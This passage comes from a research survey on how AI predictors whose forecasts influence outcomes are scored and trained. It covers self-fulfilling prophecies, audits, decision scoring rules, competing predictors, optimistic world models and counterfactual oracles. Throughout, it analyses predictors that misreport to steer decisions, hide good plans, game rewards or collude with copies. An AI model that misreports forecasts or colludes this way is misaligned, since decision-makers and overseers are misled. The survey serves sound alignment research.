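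With three outcomes, such as "holds", "leaks" and "bursts", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every influence of a given strength. When the influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee is roughly proportional to the influence's strength.

### More than one correct forecast

A forecast can have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast $x$ of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

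$$f(x) = x - \tfrac{3}{2}(x-0.1)(x-0.6)(x-0.9),$$

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. All three forecasts would be honest, but a reader with savings in the bank would much prefer the first.

The quadratic score doesn't produce that preference. The expected score is −0.09 for an honest prediction of 0.1 or 0.9, and −0.24 for 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in general, a fixed point that lies between others never gets the best expected score under a strictly proper rule. But such a rule doesn't take into account which outcome is good for people.

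A predictor that is free to misreport scores even higher. If it forecasts a run with certainty, the run happens with probability 0.946 and the expected score is −0.054. Its best expected score from a low forecast is about −0.078, which it gets by reporting a probability of about 0.03. So a newspaper that rewards its AI only for accuracy should expect it to announce a bank run and largely cause it.

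An exponential rule would bring the predictor close to a fixed point, and would favour either the highest or the lowest one, depending on which outcome the developer labels 1. Labelling "no run" as 1 would make it favour the fixed point where a run is least likely. But the developer would have to know in advance which outcome is better, and the predictor would still have a strong incentive to influence events. A discussion of the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that a forecast with only one fixed point is probably safer, since the predictor then can't choose between self-fulfilling prophecies.

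### Fixed pay with audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an auditor who compares the report with $p$, the probability that the event had before the forecast. The predictor pays an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the two. Suppose the penalty is $\tfrac{m}{2}(x-p)^2$, on top of the quadratic score. In the repair example with $a = 0.5$, the best report becomes

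$$x = 0.6 + \frac{0.1}{m}.$$

With $m = 1$ the predictor reports 0.7 instead of 1, and with $m = 10$ it reports 0.61. No finite penalty brings the report down to the true value of 0.6, because a small enough shift above it gains more from steering than it loses to the penalty. Chan proves that this holds for every strictly proper rule, except when $p$ is 0, 1/2 or 1.

Chan's solution is to pay the predictor a fixed amount, regardless of accuracy. Only the audit penalty then depends on the report, so the predictor does best by reporting $p$. This might suit a salaried human expert whose private estimates an auditor can look up in documents. Chan doubts that it carries over to algorithms and concedes that the penalty assumes some knowledge of $p$. A developer can subtract any penalty from a model's reward during training, but an auditor who could measure $p$ reliably would have little need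 for the predictor.

Reporting $p$ can also be inaccurate. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the forecast makes victory look certain. If the candidate starts with a 0.9 chance of winning, a report of 0.9 lowers it to about 0.64. The audit would reward that report even though it is badly wrong by election day.

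### Training that settles on a fixed point

So far the predictor has maximised its expected score, taking into account how its report changes the outcome. Some training methods don't produce that behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several that improve the report while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, then observe the new probability and repeat.

The simplest method is to refit. The developer publishes a report, measures how often such repairs hold, and publishes that success rate as the next report. With $a = 0.5$ and a first report of 1, the reports run 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, approaching 0.6. Refitting converges if the influence is always weaker than 1. If a report of 0.3 leads to a success rate of 0.7 and a report of 0.7 leads to a success rate of 0.3, refitting alternates between the two forever.

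Adjusting the report in small steps avoids that oscillation. After each outcome $y$, the algorithm treats $y$ as given and moves the report in the direction that would have raised the score $-(x-y)^2$. The slope is $2(y-x)$, and its average, $2(f(x)-x)$, is zero only at a fixed point. The calculation leaves out the effect of $x$ on $y$, so it does not favour predictable outcomes. Programmers call this a stop-gradient. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a forum post by Treutlein and Hudson that became part of the 2023 paper, analyses it.

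Ordinary supervised learning works this way, but reinforcement learning generally doesn't. A policy-gradient algorithm tries different reports and reinforces those that earn more. In the repair example, reports of 1 earn −0.20 and reports of 0.6 earn −0.24, so the algorithm would move towards 1. Damani and colleagues could safely use reinforcement learning for stated confidence because their model stated its confidence after answering, when it could no longer change whether the answer was right. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this safeguard when a predictor's reports go out before the outcome is settled, because the reports could then affect the outcome.

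Developers can also reintroduce the incentive to steer outcomes if they try many training configurations and keep the one with the highest total score. This selection favours predictors whose reports make outcomes predictable, even if each one learned with a stop-gradient. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that training may fail to converge, and that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations.

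They find similar behaviour in prediction markets. A trader with little weight in the market can't move the outcome much and so has little to gain from steering it. As a result, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

None of these methods searches for the best fixed point. In the bank example, refitting leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it, so a run is unlikely if the first forecast is 0.59 but likely if it is 0.61. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider these methods safer than a predictor that chooses between fixed points to improve its score. The methods are at least easier to correct, because the developer can choose the starting point.

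### Conditioning on how the forecast acts

Sometimes no report is correct. A continuous $f$ always has a fixed point, but people often act at a threshold, which makes $f$ jump. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting the probability of many Covid-19 infections. If the forecast is above one half, policy makers impose social distancing, which prevents the infections and makes the forecast wrong. If the forecast is one half or lower, they don't impose distancing and the infections happen, so the forecast is wrong again.

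Boeken and colleagues resolve this by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. In the water example, the predictor might report a 0.95 chance that the repair holds if the town reinforces the pipe and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. Both numbers can be right whatever the town does after reading them. The forecast is then forecast-invariant, meaning that once the response is known, the report has no further effect on the outcome's probability.

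This works only if the developer conditions on every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. If a high report also makes the crew careless, the chance of holding still depends on the report even given the town's decision about reinforcement, so the developer has to condition on the crew's care as well. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the developer knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is certain to exist exactly when the conditioning variables block every path from the forecast to the outcome. They admit that this may be hard to justify in practice. When the report also trains the agent, one of those paths runs through everything the agent has learned from it.

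However, a correct conditional forecast doesn't necessarily earn the highest reward. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. By falsely predicting a terrible jam there, the forecaster sends all the drivers to Route B, where traffic is more predictable, and nobody tests the false forecast.

Even the forecasts that do get tested can be false. Suppose a repair holds with probability 0.5 if the day crew does it and 0.25 if the night crew does. The predictor reports a probability for each crew, and the town uses the night crew only if the report is at most 0.4 for the day crew and at least 0.4 for the night crew. If the predictor reports honestly, the town picks the day crew and the expected quadratic score is −0.25. If it reports 0.4 for both, the town picks the night crew and the expected score is −0.21. The predictor earns more by overstating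 the night crew's chances and sending the town to the worse crew. These numbers come from an example by Boeken and colleagues, in which the incentive remains even if the decision-maker ignores the reports a third of the time and picks at random.

Their impossibility theorem generalises this. If the developer knows that the forecast is forecast-invariant but not how the reports affect the response, no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant score, guarantees that the highest-scoring forecast is correct even for the responses that actually occur. Under the theorem, a rule must work for every possible way of responding to forecasts, including perverse ones, so a developer who knows how the town chooses between actions can do better.

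The theorem is about incentives, and a predictor that only learns from data can avoid the problem. Boeken and colleagues show that if every response keeps occurring and the forecast is forecast-invariant, one round of refitting gives the correct conditional forecast, assuming enough data and a flexible enough model. Further rounds don't change it.

### Scoring only the error

The other solution from Boeken and colleagues is to remove the penalty for uncertainty, because the predictor improves that part of the score by steering. This leaves the divergence between the report and the truth, which is $(x-f(x))^2$ for the quadratic score. It is zero at a fixed point and positive elsewhere. In the repair example with $a = 0.5$, a report of 1 now receives a penalty of 0.04 and a report of 0.6 receives none.

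The developer doesn't know $f(x)$ but can estimate the divergence from several outcomes. If the predictor reports $x$ for $n$ similar repairs and a share $\hat p$ of them hold, the penalty is

$$(\hat p - x)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The second term corrects for chance, which would make $\hat p$ differ from $x$ even if the report were exactly right. If 8 of 10 repairs hold after reports of 0.6, the penalty is $0.04 - 0.018 = 0.022$. If 6 hold, the formula gives −0.027, a small bonus. Individual estimates can be far off, but their average is the true divergence for any $n$ of at least 2. The predictor's best report is therefore correct whenever a correct report exists. With conditional forecasts, the developer makes the same calculation separately for each response.

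This method needs repeated outcomes, so it can't be used to score a forecast of a single bank's failure. When there are several fixed points, it doesn't favor any of them. This removes the predictor's incentive to cause a bank run but gives it no incentive to prevent one.

It also stops rewarding the predictor for knowledge. In the earlier example of sound and shoddy repairs, if the developer groups repairs by the predictor's reports, a predictor that reports 0.4 for all of them has an average penalty of zero, and so does one that correctly reports 0.7 and 0.1. The ordinary quadratic score rewarded the second predictor more, but only because of the penalty for uncertainty. Removing the reward for steering therefore also removes the reward for telling sound repairs from shoddy ones, unless the developer can sort them without the predictor's help.

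## Predictions used to choose between actions

A predictor that forecasts the result of each possible action can earn more reward by misreporting its forecast for an action that nobody then takes, as in the traffic example. The same incentive can lead the town to choose the wrong repair.

Suppose the town can choose between two repair plans. The repair would hold with probability 0.6 under plan A and 0.1 under plan B, and the predictor knows both numbers. The town carries out the plan with the higher reported probability and pays the predictor the quadratic score for its forecast about that plan.

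| Report for A | Report for B | Plan the town takes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.1 | B | −0.09 |

The predictor does better by predicting that plan A has no chance of working, and the town gets a repair that will probably fail. The town's records won't reveal the false prediction, because repairs like plan B hold 10% of the time, as predicted. An agent rewarded based on these predictions would also learn to stop proposing plans like A.

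The predictor has an incentive to steer the agent toward the plan whose probability of success is furthest from one half. That is the best plan when every plan is more likely to succeed than fail, so the predictor gains nothing by misreporting, but it is the worst plan when every plan is more likely to fail. So the incentive does the most harm on hard problems, where the agent most needs to know which of its plans might work.

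*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes another reason to lie, which arises when forecasters are paid according to how much they improve an earlier forecast. In its example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The earlier forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims wind is certain to lose money, the company invests in solar, the worse choice, and pays the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

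### Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that choosing a better ordinary scoring rule can't solve this problem. As Hudson (2024) states the result in *Joint Scoring Rules*, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when there is a single predictor and the decision maker always takes the action with the most attractive forecast.

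A rule is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so that swapping the labels "holds" and "fails" changes no payment. It is quasi-strictly proper if the predictor can get its best expected score only when the decision maker takes the truly preferred action and the forecast for that action is correct. Under such a rule, lying about the other actions cannot raise the predictor's expected score, but it might not lower it either.

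With two outcomes, the reason is the shape of the curve $G$, which gives the expected score of a truthful forecast. A symmetric rule gives $G$ the same height at 0.1 and 0.9, and since $G$ is convex, it is lowest at one half. Plan B's probability is farther from one half than plan A's, so an honest forecast about plan B always has a higher expected score. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the expected scores are −0.33 for plan B and −0.67 for plan A.

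A developer might want a stronger rule, under which telling the truth about every action is strictly best. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule, symmetric or not, achieves this if the action is chosen deterministically. For example, one predictor might believe plan B has a 0.1 chance and another might believe 0.2. As long as the town takes plan A, any given report earns both the same amount, so the payments can't make them report different numbers for B.

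To avoid these results, the developer has to choose actions partly at random, use a score that favours good outcomes, or use more than one predictor.

### Random trials

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, worked out which scoring rules are proper for any given way of choosing an action. They showed that a strictly proper rule exists whenever every action has some chance of being the one taken. Chen and colleagues give a simple way to construct one. If the town takes action $a$ with probability $\varphi(a)$, the payment is

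$$\frac{S(q_a, y)}{\varphi(a)},$$

where $S$ is an ordinary strictly proper rule and $q_a$ is the report for the action taken. The predictor receives this payment with probability $\varphi(a)$, so the probability cancels, and its expected total is

$$\sum_a \varphi(a)\,\frac{S(q_a; p_a)}{\varphi(a)} = \sum_a S(q_a; p_a).$$

The predictor's expected score is the same as if the town could try every action, score every forecast and add up the scores. This sum doesn't depend on which action the town prefers, so the predictor gains nothing by influencing the choice.

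Suppose the town takes the plan with the higher report 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time.

| Reports for A and B | Preferred plan | Expected score without division | Expected score with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | A | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| 0 and 0.1 | B | −0.12 | −0.69 |

The occasional trials alone don't make the predictor's reports honest. Without the division, it would keep misreporting on this pair of plans until the town tried the rejected one about a third of the time. With the division, the predictor loses 0.36 by misreporting, which is the squared error in its report for plan A.

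Chen and colleagues compare the town to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and the assistant gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be graded.

The trials lower the town's success rate from 60% to 57.5% and make the predictor's score vary much more. If the town tries plan B and it holds, an honest predictor scores $-0.81/0.05 = -16.2$, although its average score is −0.33. Measuring that average to a given precision takes about 19 times as many forecasts as it would if the developer could see the results of both plans every time. If 99 rejected plans shared the 5%, the town would try each of them about once in 2,000 decisions and would have to multiply the score from each trial by about 2,000.

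The developer also cannot leave out the worst plans. Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires every action to have some chance of being tried, apart from exceptions too rare to be useful. The chance can be tiny, but the town must be willing to carry out a plan that it expects to flood a hospital. If the predictor expects that the town would not do so, honesty about that plan does not increase its expected reward.

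In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tried rules of this kind in simulations. Several agents reported probabilities for the actions available in a given situation and learned the task from the scores.

In a training run, the developer has more freedom than the town. The agent's reward comes from the report, so the developer can choose which plans to test at random, regardless of the reports. If each of 1,000 proposals has a 5% chance of a test, the predictor can't influence which forecasts get a score. All the weights are then equal, and the developer can leave them out. The agent still gets its reward at once for all 1,000 proposals, and scoring the predictor against about 50 real repairs keeps it honest.

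Developers will be tempted to test promising plans more often, since the agent is learning to propose those. Suppose they test 20% of plans with a reported chance of success of at least 0.5 and 1% of the rest, without adjusting the scores. Quadratic scores are never positive, so the predictor can raise its expected score by making a test less likely. If its estimate for a plan is 0.55, its expected score is about −0.05 for reporting 0.55 and −0.0025 for reporting 0.49. Dividing each score by the plan's probability of being tested (0.2 or 0.01) removes that incentive.

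The developer has to know these probabilities exactly. Boeken and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weights from data without bias. The developer knows the probabilities if the training code runs a lottery, but not if engineers test whatever looks interesting.

### A share of the result

Another approach is to reward the predictor with a fixed fraction of the utility the developer actually gets. Suppose that utility is 1 if the repair holds and 0 if it fails. The predictor's expected reward is then highest if the town takes plan A, because the repair is six times as likely to hold under that plan. But the predictor would get the same reward for reporting 0.9 for plan A as for reporting 0.6.

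Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show how to get an honest number as well, by selling shares at a rising price. Suppose each share pays 1 if the repair holds, and the price of the next sliver of a share equals the quantity that the predictor has already bought. Buying $q$ shares then costs $q^2/2$ in total, and the predictor expects to gain

$$pq - \frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $q = p$. The predictor stops buying when the price reaches its belief, so its purchase reveals that belief. Doubling all the amounts gives the payment

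$$2qy - q^2 = y - (q-y)^2.$$

Othman and Sandholm derived this rule for choosing the most promising action, and it has the same form as the reward Damani and colleagues used for question answering. An honest predictor expects a reward of $p^2$, which is 0.36 from plan A and 0.01 from plan B.

The same algebra explains why the ordinary quadratic score fails:

$$-(q-y)^2 = (2q-1)\,y - q^2.$$

A predictor rewarded by this score in effect holds $2q-1$ shares in the repair. For any report $q$ below one half, that number is negative, so the predictor profits when the repair fails, like an investor who sells short. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule for recommendations can never allow short-selling, and that in general the same holds when several experts advise on one decision.

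They also prove a limit on what such payments can elicit. Suppose a repair is worth 1 to the town if it holds, 0.5 if it leaks and 0 if it bursts. A plan that is certain to leak and a plan that is equally likely to hold or burst both have an expected utility of 0.5. The town might care which of the two it is getting, but no rule can strictly reward the predictor for that information and still guarantee the best recommendation for every belief the predictor might have. A bonus for getting the probabilities right is worth more for a predictable plan, so the predictor would recommend the certain leak over a gamble that was slightly better for the town.

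Boeken and colleagues found a way round this for developers who know that the options are far apart. Suppose the expected utilities of any two plans differ by more than $\Delta$. The developer pays

$$U + \Delta \cdot S',$$

where $U$ is the realised utility and $S'$ is a strictly proper score, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Steering the town to a worse plan costs the predictor more than $\Delta$ in utility and can gain it at most $\Delta$ in score, so it recommends the best plan. The score then makes the true probabilities for that plan strictly better than any others.

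The extra incentive is weak if the plans are close in value. With $\Delta = 0.05$ and a quadratic score, the expected penalty for overstating a probability by 0.2 is only 0.002. Boeken and colleagues consider a single major decision, such as whether to perform a risky operation. When an agent produces a hundred variations on one repair, there will rarely be a known gap in value between them.

The utility must be a result measured after the repair. If the developer used the predictor's own report in place of the result, $2qy - q^2$ would become $q^2$, and the predictor would do best by reporting 1 for everything. If a different model estimated the result, the predictor would learn to recommend plans that the other model overrates. The developer can use predictions to reward the agent without waiting a year, but must still wait for the result before rewarding the predictor.

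Hudson also objects that it is often hard to write down a utility function that covers everything the developer cares about, and that an outcome may change the developer's preferences or ability to report honestly. For example, a repair that disabled the pressure sensors might count as a success. A predictor with a share in the result gains from anything that raises the measured utility, including damage to the measurements.

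In a training run, the predictor's share pays only for plans that somebody carries out. If the town takes plan A, the predictor can report anything from 0 to just under 0.6 for plan B without losing money. An agent rewarded with 0.59 for proposing plan B would learn to treat it as almost as good as plan A, even if it was much worse. Paying the predictor in shares therefore works for picking one plan from a list, but the predictions for the other plans aren't trustworthy rewards.

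### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's solution keeps a symmetric score and a deterministic choice but uses at least two predictors. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's:

$$S_1 = s(q_1, y) - s(q_2, y), \qquad S_2 = -S_1.$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two reports for the action taken, and $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper rule. With more predictors, each receives its own score minus the average of the others'. For the quadratic score, the first predictor expects

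$$(q_2 - p)^2 - (q_1 - p)^2.$$

The penalty for uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, is the same for both predictors and cancels out, so neither gains from an outcome that is easy to predict. Scoring only the error had the same effect in the previous section, but it required repeated outcomes and stopped rewarding knowledge. Comparing the two predictors requires only one outcome, and a predictor that can tell sound repairs from shoddy ones outscores a rival that can't.

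The town also needs a rule for combining the reports. In Hudson's main version it is optimistic, meaning that it goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and takes the plan that then looks best. In the example, with both predictors knowing the true probabilities:

| Predictor 1 (A, B) | Predictor 2 (A, B) | Plan the town takes | Expected score of predictor 1 | Expected score of predictor 2 |
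|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | A | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.1 | B | −0.64 | 0.64 |

A predictor can't hide a good plan if the other tells the truth about it. If both hide it, as in the third row, either can gain 0.36 by telling the truth instead. A predictor that overstates a bad plan gets the town to choose it but then loses to its rival.

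Hudson proves that this combination is quasi-strictly proper. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing its own report. In every equilibrium, the town takes the action it truly prefers, and all the reports about that action are correct. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this guarantee must be zero-sum, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

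The predictors still have little reason to be accurate about rejected plans, and Hudson considers the case of an AI system that learns from the predicted outcomes of actions nobody took. The developer can again address this by choosing partly at random, but it can restrict the random choice to plans it would be willing to try if it knew the truth, which excludes the plan that might flood a hospital. Under some conditions on how the random choice is made, the predictors are then strictly better off telling the truth about all the plans that remain. However, the incentive to be accurate about a plan is proportional to the chance that the plan is tried. If the town tries a plan 5% of the time, an error of 0.2 lowers a predictor's score by only 0.002 on average.

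Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker used the forecasts to choose an action. The training deliberately let the predictor learn how its forecasts affected that choice. With an ordinary score, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but accuracy across all actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy rose and utility kept growing.

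In a second experiment, Hudson took a predictor that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train it to stop. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as removing the choice of action from the training signal, and using two differing forecasts from the same model worked faster and better. The first result makes sense because identical forecasts always tie, so changing the choice of action can't change the score. Competition with an identical copy would therefore add little for a predictor that learns only by fitting recorded outcomes. It is more useful when the training method rewards whatever raises the score.

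The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and its guarantee can fail when they don't. Suppose predictor 1 knows that plans A and B have chances of 0.6 and 0.1, while predictor 2 believes 0.4 and 0.5. If predictor 1 is honest, the town takes plan A, and predictor 1 expects to win by $(0.4-0.6)^2 = 0.04$. If it lowers its report for plan A to 0.4, the town follows predictor 2's mistaken 0.5 and takes plan B, where predictor 1 expects to win by $(0.5-0.1)^2 = 0.16$. Predictor 1 therefore benefits from misreporting plan A, even though this leads the town to choose the worse plan.

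The optimistic rule also makes the optimizer's curse worse, because the town always believes the higher of two imperfect forecasts. Hudson shows that a town maximising expected utility can instead average the reports of two predictors. With three or more, averaging can fail, because they may all understate a plan's value so badly that no single predictor can raise the average enough for the town to choose it.

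Hudson considers unequal knowledge less of a problem when one model supplies both forecasts, and found no dishonesty in the experiments where the two forecasts differed. But using one model makes a shared lie more likely. If both predictors report 0.9 for plan B, the town chooses it and each predictor scores zero. Under the ordinary quadratic score, the same lie would have lowered each predictor's score by 0.64. Two predictors that both gain from the agent's reward can therefore exaggerate together without lowering their scores. The theorem excludes this by assuming that each predictor tries only to maximize its own score and treats the other's report as fixed. Two copies of one model could drift into the same exaggeration without any agreement, and then neither would correct the other.

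## Keeping the reward out of the predictor's training

Competition between predictors fails if they all gain from the agent's reward, and deducting that gain requires knowing how large it is. It would be simpler to train a predictor that gains nothing. But the agent's reward can reach a predictor in at least four ways, even if the developer specified accuracy as its only objective.

### How the reward gets in

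Reward most directly influences the predictor's training through gradients. The agent's predicted reward depends on both the agent's parameters and the predictor's. An algorithm that adjusts both to raise that reward will improve the agent's plans but also inflate the predictor's estimates. Freezing the predictor while the agent learns, as DreamerV2 does, or using a stop-gradient prevents this, and either takes a line or two of code. However, the predictor then no longer learns which details matter for the reward, and the agent has less reason to try anything new.

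A stop-gradient isn't enough if the agent and the predictor share weights, because every update to the agent's behaviour then also changes the predictions. In the worst case, a language model proposes a repair, predicts in the same reply how likely it is to hold, and receives that probability as its reward. An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm reinforces everything in a highly rewarded reply, including the high prediction. The developer can leave the prediction out of the agent's update and score it only against the outcome, but updates to the rest of the reply will still change the shared weights. These changes won't necessarily raise the predictions, but nothing in the agent's training keeps them accurate. Freezing the shared weights, as in Dreamer 4, prevents this, but the agent then can't adapt those weights to its task. Using two separate networks also prevents it, but this takes more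 memory and computation, and neither network benefits from what the other learns.

The reward can also influence training when the developer chooses between predictors. Suppose the developer trains twenty predictors, trains an agent on each, and keeps the predictor whose agent earns the most predicted reward. If each predictor has a constant error, these errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 across predictors, and the agents are otherwise equal, the chosen predictor will overstate the success of every repair by about 0.09. Judging the agents by real repairs would remove this bias, but would favour predictors whose reports make repairs succeed, perhaps by attracting the best crew. The safe method is to compare predictors on records that none of them could have influenced. The developer then can't judge a predictor by how well an agent does with it, which is the most natural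 test.

The last way the reward can enter the predictor's training is through retraining on data that the predictor's own reports helped to produce. Suppose a plan succeeds 50% of the time with an ordinary crew and 80% with the best one, and the town sends the best crew whenever the report is at least 0.6. If the predictor overestimates the plan's chances and reports 0.6, the town sends the best crew and the plan starts succeeding 80% of the time. A predictor retrained on those results will report 0.8, so the town will keep sending the best crew. The agent learns that the plan is excellent, although the crew is responsible for the higher success rate. A developer can avoid this by training only on data from before anybody used the predictor, but such data contain nothing about the agent's newer proposals.

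### Optimism on purpose

In their Optimistic World Models, Mete and colleagues use the gradient route on purpose, through this term in the predictor's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \; - \; \eta \sum_{\ell} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the predictor's probability for the next state, given the current state and action, in a trajectory the predictor generated. The advantage $A_\ell$ measures how much better the imagined rewards were than the agent's estimate for that state. The entropy $H$ discourages the predictor from becoming too certain, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the two parts.

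Minimising this loss raises the predicted probability of a transition if the rewards that followed were better than expected, and lowers it if they were worse. The loss has the same form as the one that trains the policy, with the probability of the next state in place of the probability of the action. The predictor is therefore trained as if it could choose what happens next. The ordinary loss counteracts this by penalising predictions that don't fit the real data.

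The balance between the two depends on how much data there is. In a simplified version without the entropy term, suppose the agent is proposing a plan that makes up a share $k$ of all the records, and a fraction $p$ of those repairs held. The predictor chooses the report $q$ that maximises

$$k\,\bigl[\,p\ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\bigr] + \alpha q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q - p = \frac{\alpha}{k}\,q(1-q).$$

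This is the formula for a stake under the logarithmic score, with $w = \alpha/k$. The report is more exaggerated for a plan with few records, and it is 1 for a plan with none.

Optimism helps exploration, because an agent otherwise never tries the plans that its predictor underrates. It turns the underestimate into an overestimate, so the agent tries the plan and uses the results to correct the prediction. The idea comes from control theory. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proved that a method of this kind settles on the best policy in the long run if $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of observations.

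Mete and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.0001 and tested the method on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the optimistic version of DreamerV3 averaged 152.68% and the original averaged 97.45%.

Judging by the scores for each game, Krull and Up N Down account for about 97% of this gain, and the average over the other 24 games rose by less than two percentage points. In Krull the median run got worse, falling from 8,955 points to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs must have raised the mean. Across all the games, the mean score rose in 14, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. The method looks more useful in games with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. In Private Eye, for example, it scored nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples. The value of $\alpha$ also has to be small.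 With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent did badly at swinging up and balancing a pole.

In a game, real play corrects the exaggeration, but nothing corrects it when the predicted reward is final. If the agent proposes an untried repair that nobody carries out, it still receives its reward, and the predictor's report stays close to 1. The agent therefore learns to propose the plans that the predictor knows least about.

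### One objective for the predictor and the policy

An earlier method went further and trained the predictor and the policy to maximise the same quantity. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, wanted to fix the mismatch between a predictor trained for accuracy and a policy trained for reward. Apart from constants that come from discounting later rewards, both parts maximise the expected total of

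$$\tilde r = \log r + \log \frac{p}{q}$$

over simulated trajectories, where $r$ is the reward, $p$ is the true probability of the simulated transition and $q$ is the predictor's. The second term is a penalty for transitions that the predictor considers more likely than they really are.

The best predictor under this objective is not an accurate one. It gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its reward. Suppose a repair that holds earns 1, a repair that fails earns 0.25 (the method needs positive rewards), and the true chance of holding is 0.4. The best predictor simulates success with probability

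$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.25} \approx 0.73.$$

The average simulated reward is about 0.80, while the true average is 0.55. The penalty corrects this overestimate exactly, because $\tilde r$ equals $\ln 0.55$ whether the simulated repair holds or fails. In longer tasks the correction is not exact, but Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return. A policy that scores well in the optimistic simulation after the penalty will therefore also do well in reality.

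The guarantee depends on knowing $p/q$. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate this ratio with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones, so the guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. For repairs that take a year to evaluate, there may be too few real transitions to train the classifier. The predictor's own output is also useless as a report, because anyone who reads the 0.73 without the penalty will be misled.

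### Scoring only the answers that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, took the opposite approach and cut the connection between the predictor's reward and the use of its reports. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. In their counterfactual oracle, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the outcome and pays a proper score. The rest of the time, people do read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero and its episode ends before they read it. With $I = 1$ for an erasure and $I = 0$ otherwise, the reward is

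$$R = I \cdot S(q, y).$$

The oracle's best report is the probability that the repair will hold if nobody sees the report. The oracle can't earn anything by steering the outcome, because it is scored only in cases where its answers have no influence. It also can't gain from an agent's reward, because it earns nothing for a report that someone uses as a reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. If it became public, investors reacted to it, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 20 with the forecast hidden, the network predicts 20, and if that forecast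 is made public, the company earns $14 + 12 = 26$. A public forecast of 35 would be correct, because the company would then earn $14 + 21 = 35$.

*Contest*, a forum post about questions to ask such oracles, warns that the answer may describe a world we don't live in. Sometimes people want such an answer, because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, anyone who asks about future risks hopes people will act on the forecast and prove it wrong. A town should ask a counterfactual oracle to learn which pipes will burst if it does nothing, but not to learn how a repair will turn out after the crews have read the forecast.

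The hidden cases also have to be real tests. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone gives the treatment even after an erasure. The town would therefore have to carry out some repairs without seeing the forecasts for them. It also couldn't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle would then be predicting an outcome influenced by the second one's answer. This is a serious restriction for a training run that asks thousands of nearly identical questions.

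A commenter on *oracle paper*, a forum discussion of the design, suggested that oracles might still cooperate. If each expects the others to reason as it does, they could all give the same manipulative answer until somebody acts on it and rewards them. The reply was that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls this property episodic myopia. The reply is right about the reward, but it rules out cooperation only if the trained system pursues that reward and nothing else.

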